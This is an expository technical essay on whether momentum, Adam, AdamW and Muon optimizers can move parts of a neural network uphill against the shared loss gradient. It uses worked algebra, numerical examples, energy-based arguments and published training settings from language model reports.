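# Whether momentum and adaptive optimizers depart from following one shared loss gradient

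## One loss, one gradient and what would count as a departure

Gradient descent is the basic method for training a neural network. A network has parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Training aims to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. At each step, gradient descent computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly, then moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

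Under plain gradient descent, every parameter's update derives from the same loss, so it seems that no part of a network could grow in a way that harms the whole. Engineers rarely train large networks this way. They use momentum, Adam or Muon, which change the updates, and some parameters then sometimes move in a direction that raises the current loss. This may raise the question of whether these optimizers allow something similar to genes that spread through a population while harming the organisms that carry them.

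### Loss, gradient and component

Write θ for the full list of parameters, θᵢ for a single one, and L for the shared loss, an average over all the training data. Each parameter has a slope gᵢ, the rate at which L rises as θᵢ increases while everything else stays put. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Gradient descent takes the step

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η gᵢ

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets how far the parameters move.

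The loss may have several terms. For example, *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a language model trained with an extra prediction loss, weighted at 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 after that. The weighted sum is still one number with one gradient, so what follows still applies.

Computing the exact ("full-batch") gradient would take a pass through all the training data at every step. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a random sample that is small relative to the full dataset. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open language models, lists minibatches of 8 to 34 million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The pre-training runs used 5 to 22 trillion tokens, so each step covered only one or two millionths of the total.

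A component is any chosen group of parameters, such as a neuron, a layer, or a circuit (a set of parameters that together carry out some recognisable computation). The definition is deliberately loose because nothing in the update step marks boundaries between components.

### What each component contributes to a step

Suppose every parameter moves by some small amount Δθᵢ. To first order, which means ignoring everything that depends on the square of the step, the loss changes by slope times movement, added up over all parameters:

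ΔL ≈ g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + g₃Δθ₃ + …

A component's share of the change is the part of this sum that runs over its own parameters. If the share is positive, the component has taken an uphill step.

Under full-batch gradient descent, each parameter moves by Δθᵢ = −ηgᵢ and so contributes −ηgᵢ² to the first-order change in the loss. A component's contribution is the sum over its parameters, which equals −η times the squared length of its piece of the gradient. This is never positive, so to first order no component's own movement raises the loss, whatever the network and however one divides it into components.

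An uphill step by one parameter is weak evidence of a departure from the shared gradient, because the network as a whole can still go downhill. Suppose three parameters have slopes 3, −1 and 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.01. Gradient descent moves them by −0.03, +0.01 and −0.005. Multiplying each slope by its move gives the parameter's contribution to the change in loss, to first order. The contributions are −0.09, −0.01 and −0.0025, for a total of −0.1025. If another update rule moved the middle parameter by −0.01 instead, that parameter would step uphill and contribute +0.01, but the total would still be negative, at −0.0825.

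The result only describes how parameters move. A component with no effect on the loss has zero gradient and doesn't change, so useless components in a trained network need no special explanation.

This argument has two limits, the first of which is that the steps have to be small. The sum leaves out terms that involve pairs of parameters, so with a large step two components can overshoot together even though each move alone would have lowered the loss. Suppose the loss is (a + b − 1)² and both parameters start at zero, where the loss is 1. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.6 moves each parameter to 1.2. Either move alone would lower the loss to 0.04, but both together raise it to 1.96.

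The other limit is that a minibatch only estimates the slope. The parameter moves against this estimate, so its effect on the shared loss is −η times the true slope times the estimate. Over many random samples the estimates average out to the true slope, and the average effect is −η times the true slope squared, as before. But on any single step the estimate can have the wrong sign, most likely where the true slope is close to zero, and the parameter then moves uphill on the shared loss. A fair baseline for momentum or Adam is therefore plain minibatch gradient descent, in which parameters already move uphill on some steps.

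### The update rules

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum or average of past ones. The oldest version is the heavy-ball method, which Polyak introduced in 1964. For each parameter it keeps a running quantity m:

m ← βm + g

θ ← θ − ηm

The number β lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) writes the step as a sum over all gradients so far, in which the gradient from k steps ago has weight βᵏ. With β at 0.9, a gradient from ten steps back has about a third of its original weight, and one from fifty steps back has about half a percent. The weights add up to roughly 1/(1 − β), here 10. Many programs multiply each new gradient by 1 − β so that m is a true average, which only changes the scale of the learning rate.

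Adam, which Kingma and Ba proposed in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of its squared gradients. In the notation used so far, the rule that Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, analyse is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

m is the momentum, v is the second-moment estimate, and β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of these two averages. Both averages are too small at first because they start at zero, so Adam uses the corrected values m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ⁿ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ⁿ), where n is the step number. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

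At Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its size, so their ratio is plus or minus one and every parameter moves by about η, whether its slope is large or a thousand times smaller. This is sign descent, and *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) points out that Adam reduces to it exactly when β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero. At later steps, a parameter whose gradients keep agreeing in sign and size still moves by about η, but one whose gradients keep flipping sign hardly moves because its m̂ is small relative to its √v̂.

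AdamW is Adam with weight decay. At each step it also subtracts ηλθ from the parameter θ, where λ is a small constant. This shrinks every weight towards zero unless the gradient updates offset it.

Adam handles each parameter separately, whereas some other methods work on a whole weight matrix at a time. Shampoo (Gupta et al., 2018) tracks how the rows of a matrix's gradient vary together and how its columns do, then multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices derived from these statistics. Muon splits the momentum of a weight matrix into the independent directions in which it acts and gives them all nearly equal strength. In symbols, it replaces M = UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes computing with ten rounds of matrix multiplication. A matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step is called a preconditioner. Adam's is diagonal, meaning that it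 scales each parameter's gradient without mixing it with any other, while Shampoo and Muon do mix parameters.

### What developers use

As far as outsiders can tell, developers train large language models with AdamW, Muon, or both. Dereich and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about pre-training the 28 highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite ranking. Every optimizer that had been disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Several developers disclose nothing, so the optimizers used for some of the strongest models are not publicly known.

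The reports that do give details agree quite closely. All six K2-Horizon models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, were trained using AdamW with β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.95. NVIDIA used the same optimizer and values for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with minibatches of about 25 million tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model's larger successor kept that recipe apart from a few adjustments, chiefly to the learning-rate schedule, which implies that it also used AdamW. Orvieto and Gower describe 0.9 and 0.95 as the common choice in language modelling, against 0.9 and 0.999 elsewhere in deep learning. Plain momentum is still used for image and recurrent networks, but Cattaneo and Shigida note that it does worse than adaptive methods on transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

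Much of the rest now uses Muon, though never for a whole network in these reports. Z.ai used it for all of GLM-4.5 except the word embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), the biases and the normalization weights. DeepSeek divided V4 similarly, keeping AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head, the normalization weights and a few other small parts.

Its next model is more mixed still, with three update rules in one network. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the team applied Muon separately to each attention head's query and key weights, because heads differ and a single preconditioner fits them badly. The team used momentum followed by repeated rescaling of rows and columns for the embeddings and the prediction head, and kept AdamW for biases, scaling factors and normalization weights. What the optimizer does to a component of such a model therefore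 depends on which parameters the component contains.

### Five cases and how to tell them apart

All of these rules can move individual parameters uphill, and the causes can be quite different. The five cases below describe effects rather than optimizers, so a single optimizer such as Adam can show several at once.

Rescaling is the mildest departure. The step still derives from the current gradient, but the update rule stretches, shrinks or mixes parts of that gradient. The test for rescaling replaces all the stored gradients with the current full-data gradient, then sums slope times movement over all parameters. If the optimizer only rescales, this sum is negative whenever the gradient is not zero, and movement stops exactly where the gradient is zero. Each parameter also passes this test on its own with a diagonal preconditioner, but some may fail with a matrix preconditioner even though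 the sum stays negative.

A delayed response is continued movement along past gradients after the current gradient has changed. Its distinguishing feature is that it fades. If the new gradient keeps its direction, the movement must turn to follow it within the optimizer's memory, which is roughly a hundred steps for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. That is very short compared with the longest K2-Horizon runs, which had 1.1 million steps. Uphill movement that lasts thousands of steps needs another explanation.

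Training may also in effect lower a changed objective, a function that differs from L but is the same for every parameter. Weight decay under plain gradient descent is the textbook example, since it in effect follows the gradient of L plus a penalty on large weights. Exempting biases from the decay, as DeepSeek does, leaves the objective shared, because the penalty is still one function, which doesn't depend on the biases. The test is whether the gradient of a single function accounts for the average movement of all the parameters. Cattaneo and Shigida derive such a function for heavy-ball momentum. A component may then raise L while lowering the modified loss, but it gains nothing over other components.

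An objective that differs between parameters is a stronger departure, and engineers sometimes build one in. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a small add-on module that drafts several tokens ahead. In the later stages of training, the module learns alongside the main network, but the team blocks the gradients of its drafting objective from reaching that network. The model also chooses between many specialised sub-networks, or experts, for each token, and the biases that steer this choice are adjusted according to the experts' workload, not the loss gradient. To tell whether an optimizer can produce such a split when nobody designed one, we can look at where the parameters settle. The shared loss L gives every training example the same weight. If two parameters settle at points that correspond to different weightings of the examples, they have followed different objectives, even though both received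 their gradients from L.

Only independent gain would be comparable to the genes. It requires a component that grows or persists against the shared loss gradient, an update rule that causes this, and an effect that outlasts the optimizer's memory. A different objective for each parameter is not enough, because a parameter can settle in the wrong place without any component growing. Showing independent gain would require adding up a component's share of the loss change over many steps, using slopes computed from far more data than one minibatch to average out sampling noise. The total would have to stay positive well after the old gradients had lost their weight. The next step would be to run plain gradient descent from the same starting point on the same data. If the component grows just as much, the update rule is not the cause.

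Weight decay makes the test harder to pass for persistence without growth. At the learning rate and weight decay that *K2-Horizon* lists for its 32-billion-parameter model, a weight that is subject to decay and receives no gradient would shrink by half in about 77,000 steps, or about 7 percent of the run. If a component made of weights subject to decay keeps its size to the end, something must have kept rebuilding it, and the obvious candidate is the shared loss gradient.

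## Algebra of a single step: rescaled and mixed gradients

Adam and Muon differ from gradient descent in several ways at once, so it helps to begin with a single step that has no memory and no sampling noise. The update then depends only on the current full-batch gradient g. For a large family of optimizers it has the form

Δθ = −ηPg

where P is the preconditioner. Plain gradient descent is the case where P leaves the gradient unchanged. Adam's diagonal P has entries 1/(√v̂ + ε), and *PolarGrad* (2025) accordingly treats Adam and its relatives as preconditioned gradient methods.

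### Why a preconditioned step lowers the loss

Suppose P is diagonal with positive entries pᵢ. Parameter i then moves by −ηpᵢgᵢ, so the preconditioner changes the size of its step but not the sign. This step contributes −ηpᵢgᵢ² to the first-order change in the loss. As with plain gradient descent, the contribution is never positive, so no parameter's or component's step increases the loss to first order.

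The source of the pᵢ doesn't matter as long as they are positive. Adam computes them from past squared gradients, but with β₁ = 0 every parameter would still move against the sign of its current slope. The memory in Adam's second-moment estimate therefore can't by itself move a parameter uphill.

A preconditioner that mixes parameters needs a different condition. A symmetric matrix P is positive definite if xᵀPx is greater than zero for every list of numbers x that isn't all zeros. The first-order change in the loss is then

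ΔL ≈ gᵀΔθ = −η gᵀPg

This is negative whenever g is not zero. The step is also zero only where g is zero, because Pg = 0 would make gᵀPg zero. Every positive definite preconditioner therefore passes the test for rescaling, for any network and loss.

The step still has to be small enough for the loss to fall. If the loss curves upward by at most K in any direction, and P stretches no direction by more than a factor p, then the loss falls for every learning rate η below 2/(Kp). The second-order term is at most ½Kη²|Pg|², and |Pg|² is at most p times gᵀPg, so below this limit the first-order decrease, ηgᵀPg, is larger.

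### Steepest descent with different measures of size

The proof doesn't explain why anyone would pick one preconditioner over another. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, offer one account. They switch off the running averages in Adam and Shampoo and show that what remains is steepest descent, with an unusual way of measuring how large a step is. Such a measure is called a norm, written ‖Δθ‖. Steepest descent picks the step that minimises

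gᵀΔθ + (λ/2)‖Δθ‖²

The left-hand term is the predicted change in the loss, and the other term penalises large steps, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The step can be written as ct, where c is its length and t is a direction of size one. The best direction makes gᵀt as negative as possible. If that minimum is −D, the best length minimises −cD + λc²/2, which gives c = D/λ. The predicted change in the loss is then −D²/λ, which is negative for any norm as long as the gradient isn't zero.

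| What the norm measures | Direction of the step | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the whole step | −g | Gradient descent |
| Largest move by any one parameter (infinity norm) | −sign(g) | Adam without averaging or ε |
| Most that the change in a weight matrix can stretch any input (spectral norm) | −UVᵀ | Shampoo without accumulation, Muon without momentum |

Which direction is steepest depends on how step size is measured. Suppose the slopes are 3, −1 and 0.5, as before, and no parameter may move by more than 0.01. Sign descent moves all three by that much and lowers the loss by 0.045 to first order. Gradient descent, scaled so that its largest move is also 0.01, lowers it by only about 0.034. But if both steps must have the same Euclidean length as the sign step, gradient descent lowers the loss more, by about 0.055.

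The singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ splits a weight matrix's gradient G into independent patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. Shampoo without accumulation computes (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4). Each outer factor divides every singular value by the square root of its original value, so together they set the singular values to 1 and leave UVᵀ. Muon's ideal step is the same matrix, which *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) writes as (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G, a preconditioner times the gradient. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces the idea to pre-Muon work by Carlson and colleagues in 2015 on restricted Boltzmann machines, an earlier type of network.

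Different layers can also use different norms. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that they should, since a table of word embeddings and an ordinary weight matrix are used differently even if they have the same shape. The first-order change in the loss is a sum over layers, so if each layer's rule makes its own term negative, the total is negative. So using several update rules in one network, as DeepSeek does, does not by itself create a conflict between layers.

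The choice of norm may not explain why these optimizers work well. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type language models with updates of the form (GGᵀ)^(−c) G, where c = 0 gives gradient descent and c = ½ gives Muon. The best values of c lay between ½ and 1. When c is above ½, the update is largest along the gradient's weakest directions, and they proved that such an update is not steepest descent under any norm that depends only on singular values. They also built an optimizer that replaces the gradient's singular values with random positive numbers, and it performed about as well as Muon.

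Even the random version is a descent method. If it replaces the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … with positive numbers p₁, p₂, …, the first-order change in the loss is −η(σ₁p₁ + σ₂p₂ + …), which is negative. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes and a smooth loss that is bounded below, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. So the norm account describes the step correctly but doesn't explain Muon's performance, and positive multipliers are enough to guarantee that the loss falls.

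### How one parameter can move uphill

Once the preconditioner mixes parameters, the guarantee covers only their total. Consider two parameters with slopes 1 and −0.2, and a preconditioner with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 1.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.1, so it is positive definite. Multiplying it by the gradient gives

1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0.82

0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.70

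Per unit of learning rate, the step is therefore (−0.82, −0.70). The second parameter decreases, even though increasing it would lower the loss, because most of its movement comes from the first parameter's slope. This decrease adds 0.14 to the loss, while the first parameter's movement subtracts 0.82, for a total change of −0.68. Plain gradient descent would have moved the parameters by −1 and +0.2, changing the loss by −1.04.

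The same thing can happen to larger components. Let A be a component and B the rest of the network. A's share of the change in the loss is

−η (g_AᵀP_AA g_A + g_AᵀP_AB g_B)

where P_AA is the block of P that acts within A, and P_AB the block that carries B's gradient into A. The term in P_AA always lowers the loss. The other term can have either sign, so A goes uphill only if the gradient carried over from B opposes A's own gradient and outweighs it. In the two-parameter example, this requires the slopes to have opposite signs and the second to be less than 0.9 times as large as the first. Breeders know a similar effect as the correlated response to selection, in which selecting for one trait also changes another.

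A component whose own gradient is zero can also move. It shifts by −ηP_AB g_B, even though this shift contributes nothing to the first-order change in the loss. Plain gradient descent would leave it in place.

Muon can also move an individual weight in the direction that, taken alone, would raise the loss. This isn't obvious, because Muon's preconditioner depends on the gradient itself, but a 2 × 2 example shows it. Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix has rows (2, 0.5) and (2, 2). The nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ, has rows of about (0.94, −0.35) and (0.35, 0.94), and Muon subtracts η times this matrix. The top-right weight has a slope of 0.5, so decreasing it would lower the loss, but Muon increases it by about 0.35η.

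This gradient is the sum of two patterns, with strengths of about 3.39 and 0.89. The stronger pattern contributes about +1.10 to the slope of the top-right weight and the weaker one contributes −0.60, for a total of +0.50. Muon sets both strengths to one, which changes the contributions to about +0.324 and −0.676, so their sum becomes negative.

| Weight | Slope | Movement (times η) | Contribution to loss (times η) |
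|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | −0.94 | −1.87 |
| Top right | 0.5 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −0.94 | −1.87 |

The total is −4.27η, the negative of the sum of the two singular values. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) derives this as the largest first-order decrease in loss possible for a step of the same spectral norm. A gradient descent step scaled down to that norm would lower the loss by about 3.62η.

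Without momentum or noise, ideal Muon can move single weights uphill, or groups that cut across rows and columns, but not a whole row or column. Row i's share of the first-order change in loss is −η times the i-th diagonal entry of G(UVᵀ)ᵀ, which equals UΣUᵀ. This matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so no row as a whole goes uphill. The same argument with VΣVᵀ covers the columns. In an ordinary layer, a row holds the weights into one neuron and a column holds the weights out of one, so the restriction applies to the kinds of component that researchers usually study. Not every positive definite preconditioner has this restriction. If the two parameters in the earlier example were each a whole row, one row would go uphill.

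Muon also mixes only within the matrix it receives, so different layers don't affect each other's steps through the preconditioner. Attention heads don't either in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which treats each head's query and key weights separately.

### Diagonal scaling and directions in weight space

Adam's scaling is diagonal, so without momentum or noise it can't produce these uphill steps in any group of parameters. But if we describe the network by combinations of parameters instead of individual ones, a diagonal preconditioner can mix the combinations, so this guarantee no longer holds.

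With slopes of 1 and −0.2 again, sign descent moves the parameters by −η and +η. Along the direction (1, 2)/√5, the slope is about 0.27 and the step is about +0.45η, so the step goes uphill. This adds 0.12η to the loss, and the movement at right angles reduces the loss by 1.32η. The uphill movement might matter if a network stores something it has learned as a direction spread over many weights rather than in particular weights.

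Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, show that the choice of axes also affects training speed. They compared sign descent with gradient descent on bowl-shaped losses in 100 dimensions, where a tenth of the directions curved far more sharply than the rest. Sign descent was clearly better when the bowl's axes lined up with the parameter axes, but after a random rotation the two methods did about equally well.

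The scaling can also move weights in directions absent from the training data. A neuron's gradient is a combination of the inputs it has received, so gradient descent changes its weights only within the span of those inputs. *Normalized Direction-Preserving Adam* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2017) points out that Adam doesn't stay within this span. If every input to a neuron is a multiple of (2, 1), for example, the gradient is too. But a sign step goes along (1, 1), which has a component along (1, −2), a direction perpendicular to every training input. Movement along (1, −2) doesn't change the training loss, but it can change how the neuron responds to new inputs. The paper proposes using one scale for each neuron's whole weight vector, which preserves the direction of its gradient.

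### Updates that are not the gradient of any function

A rescaled gradient is often not the gradient of any function. For example, the loss θ₁² + θ₁θ₂ + θ₂² has slopes 2θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ + 2θ₂. Suppose the preconditioner triples the second slope to 3θ₁ + 6θ₂. If some function had the resulting pair of slopes, the first would change with θ₂ at the same rate as the second changes with θ₁, since both rates would equal the function's mixed second derivative. The rates are 1 and 3, so no such function exists.

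The general test is to collect all these rates into a matrix of derivatives and check whether it is symmetric. If it is symmetric everywhere, the update is the gradient of some function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this test for systems in which several networks train on different losses. It splits the matrix into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part can make training cycle. In its simplest case, one player changes x to lower xy while the other changes y to lower −xy. The slopes are y and −x, and the two players circle the origin without settling.

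The asymmetry of a preconditioned gradient is different because one loss still falls at every step. The path can't circle back to its starting point, because the loss there is higher. With a fixed preconditioner, the method is just gradient descent in different coordinates. If P = AAᵀ and we describe the network by φ, where θ = Aφ, then the gradient with respect to φ is Aᵀg. A plain gradient step changes φ by −ηAᵀg, and so changes θ by −ηAAᵀg, which is −ηPg. In the two-parameter example, one parameter moves uphill because of the choice of coordinates. If we track the sum and the difference of the two parameters instead, both go downhill, and their contributions of −0.608 and −0.072 add up to the same −0.68.

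*Generalized potential games* (Duong, Dang-Ha and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the test that allows for this. If multiplying the rows of the matrix by fixed positive weights makes it symmetric, all the players are in effect lowering one common function, each at its own rate. In the example with the tripled slope, dividing the second row by three makes the matrix symmetric. In the game with xy and −xy, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1, and no positive weights can make them equal.

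The preconditioners in Adam and Muon change during training, so there may be no single change of coordinates that works everywhere. But the descent proof uses only the value of P at the current point, so the loss still falls. Duong and colleagues also extend their definition to updates that are a nonlinear function of one common gradient. Sign descent and Muon without momentum have roughly this form, except that both are discontinuous at some points, while the definition assumes smoothness.

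Asymmetry alone is therefore weak evidence of conflict. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a case where the update is a gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix, yet it fails the symmetry test. The training rule in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) fails because it deliberately blocks part of the gradient, and the resulting updates need not minimise anything. A failed test rules out a modified loss whose plain gradient matches the update, but showing that parameters have different objectives would also require showing that no common loss keeps falling.

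### Small gradients under Adam

Preconditioning does make a practical difference to components with small gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, note that multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by a constant c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so their ratio stays the same. A parameter whose gradients are 1,000 times smaller than another's therefore takes the same steps, provided both sets of gradients follow the same pattern over time. This holds until the gradients are small enough for ε (10⁻⁸ by default) to matter. The table gives the size of the first step.

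| Slope | Gradient descent | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻² η | 1.000 η |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ η | 0.999 η |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ η | 0.500 η |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ η | 0.001 η |

Gradient descent changes a weight slowly when its slope is small. Suppose a weight slightly raises the loss, with a constant slope of 10⁻⁶, and would have to move by 0.5 to stop doing so. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent needs 500 million steps, while Adam needs about 500. A larger learning rate would speed up gradient descent, but parameters with large slopes limit how large it can be. So a slightly harmful component could survive a whole training run under gradient descent, while Adam would remove it quickly if its slopes kept their signs. Minibatch noise weakens this effect by enlarging √v̂, which shortens Adam's steps. Adam's invariance to gradient scale also lets it build up slightly useful components,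 including those for rare features, faster than gradient descent does.

Gradients in large models do become small enough for ε to matter. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports a 4.8-billion-parameter model, trained at the very high learning rate of 0.3, in which the typical gradient in one layer fell to about 10⁻⁸ and the updates shrank. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) found gradients well below 10⁻⁸ in four layers of another large model. A whole layer can therefore regain some of the protection from large updates that Adam normally removes.

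Engineers tend to treat this as a fault. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lowers ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and lower still for some of the largest runs. *Don't be lazy* (2025) gives rules for shrinking ε as networks become wider and deeper. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) removes ε by using an arctangent in Adam's formula, which restores the invariance for gradients of any size.

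Muon has a similar invariance for a whole matrix and for each pattern within it, since a weak pattern ends up as strong as a dominant one, but in practice this is only approximate. The simplest method that Bernstein and Newhouse describe shrinks the gradient matrix to a standard size, then repeatedly replaces each singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³, using only matrix multiplication. In the 2 × 2 example, the weaker pattern starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.9996 after six rounds. A very weak pattern grows by at most a factor of 1.5 per round, or about 58 over ten rounds, so one that starts a million times weaker than the strongest would still be close to zero. Other polynomials raise weak patterns faster, but with any fixed number of rounds, Muon also leaves sufficiently weak patterns close to zero.

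## Analysis of momentum: uphill steps and the modified loss

With exact gradients and small steps, a diagonal preconditioner never moves a parameter uphill. Momentum removes this guarantee, even for a network with a single parameter, because an average of past gradients can keep its sign after the current gradient changes sign.

### A parameter that overshoots

Take the loss L = ½θ², whose slope at any point is θ and whose minimum is at zero. Heavy-ball momentum starts at θ = 1 with m = 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.9. The first step sets m to 1 and moves θ to 0.9. The second sets m to 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 = 1.8 and moves θ to 0.72. The momentum keeps growing for a while although the slope is shrinking, and θ runs through

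1, 0.9, 0.72, 0.486, 0.227, −0.029, −0.257

After the fifth step, θ has just passed the minimum and the slope is −0.029, so increasing θ would lower the loss. But m is still about 2.3 at the sixth step, which decreases θ by another 0.227 and raises the loss from 0.0004 to 0.033. The next three steps also go uphill, taking θ to −0.604 and the loss to 0.182, before θ turns back on the tenth step. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would multiply θ by 0.9 at each step and never cross zero.

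On this loss with β = 0.9, heavy-ball momentum overshoots the minimum only if the learning rate is above about 0.0026. *Adaptive Memory Momentum via a Model-Based Framework for Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) proves that on bowl-shaped losses whose axes line up with the parameters, every parameter approaches its minimum steadily from one side if the learning rate is low enough.

### Energy that falls while the loss rises

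The name "heavy ball" comes from a physical picture in which the parameters roll downhill with some friction. If d is the latest move, the update rule is

d ← βd − ηg

Let each step take √η units of time, so that the velocity is u = d/√η. For small steps, the rule then becomes

du/dt = −cu − g, with c = (1 − β)/√η

The first term is friction and the second is the downhill force. Now define the energy as E = L + ½|u|², the loss plus a kinetic term. The loss changes at the rate gᵀu and the kinetic term at the rate uᵀ(−cu − g). The two terms in gᵀu cancel, which leaves

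dE/dt = −c|u|²

The energy therefore falls whenever the parameters are moving, even if gᵀu is positive and the loss is rising.

In terms of individual steps, the kinetic term is |d|²/(2η). *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (2026) builds its convergence proof on the same two terms plus two small corrections. In the example they take these values:

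| Step | θ | Loss | Kinetic energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.118 | 0.274 | 0.392 |
| 5 | −0.029 | 0.000 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 6 | −0.257 | 0.033 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| 7 | −0.436 | 0.095 | 0.160 | 0.255 |
| 9 | −0.604 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.195 |

The total also falls at every discrete step if the learning rate times the largest upward curvature of the loss is at most 1 − β². For β = 0.9 that limit is 0.19, and the product in the example is 0.1. This holds even if the loss is not bowl-shaped. Since the kinetic term is never negative, the loss can rise from any point in the run by at most the kinetic energy at that point, and a run that starts without momentum never rises above its starting loss.

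Other proofs use similar quantities. *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (2018) constructs a function that falls steadily even when the loss and the distance to the solution do not. *Provable Acceleration of Heavy Ball beyond Quadratics* (2022) adds a multiple of the squared length of the last step to the loss and lets β change during training.

### The energy of Adam

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cautious Optimizers*, give energies of this kind for a family of optimizers that includes Adam. In continuous time, each parameter under Adam follows

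dθ/dt = −m/(√v + ε)

dm/dt = a(g − m)

dv/dt = b(g² − v)

where a and b are the speeds at which the two averages forget, in the same ratio as 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂. The energy is the loss plus m²/(2a(√v + ε)) for every parameter, and it never increases if b ≤ 4a.

The factor of four comes from the kinetic term, which is roughly m²/√v. The decay of m shrinks this term at a relative rate of 2a. The decay of v shrinks the denominator, which increases the term at a relative rate of at most b/2. The decrease is at least as large as the increase when b ≤ 4a. *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) gives the condition in terms of the usual decay rates as 3 + β₂ > 4β₁, which always holds when β₁ is no larger than β₂. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the two sides are 3.95 and 3.6.

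Violating the condition doesn't necessarily make Adam unstable. *Fokker-Planck analysis and invariant laws for a continuous-time stochastic model* (2026) notes that the condition is only sufficient for this particular energy, and derives a second sufficient condition that doesn't restrict b. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) concludes that under continuous-time Adam, as under heavy-ball momentum, the loss may rise along the way but can't end up higher than it started.

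These results assume tiny steps and exact gradients, and the basic versions leave out weight decay. With weight decay, *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) guarantees that the energy falls only while a residual exceeds a constant times the decay strength. The residual combines the size of the gradient, the size of the momentum and the error in the second-moment estimate. AdamW may therefore raise this energy slightly near a minimum, as one would expect if weight decay pulls the parameters towards a different resting point.

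Liang and colleagues also cover signed momentum, which is sign descent with m in place of the gradient. Its energy is the loss plus the sum of the absolute values of m. They propose changing all of these optimizers to skip the update for any parameter that would move uphill according to its current gradient, so that for small steps the loss falls along with the energy. They tested this change on language models.

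### How long the delay lasts

The energy limits the height of the climb but doesn't give its duration. Suppose a parameter has had a slope of 1 for a long time, so that Adam's average m is also 1, and the slope then changes to −r and stays there. After n steps,

m = β₁ⁿ − r(1 − β₁ⁿ)

This changes sign once β₁ⁿ drops below r/(1 + r). For β₁ = 0.9 the delays are:

| New slope | Steps until m changes sign |
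|---|---|
| −1 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 23 |
| −0.01 | 44 |
| −0.001 | 66 |

When the slope reverses but keeps the same size, the parameter moves uphill for six steps and covers about 2.4 learning rates in total. If the new slope is ten times weaker, the uphill movement still lasts only about 22 steps, because the old gradients decay exponentially.

If the slope drops to zero, the parameter coasts with nothing pushing it back. Both averages decay, so each step is β₁/√β₂ times as long as the one before. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the steps add up to about 9 learning rates. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common in language modelling, they add up to about 12 because the denominator shrinks faster. With β₂ below 0.81, the steps would grow until the denominator became small enough for ε to limit them, but none of the published settings described earlier are close to that value.

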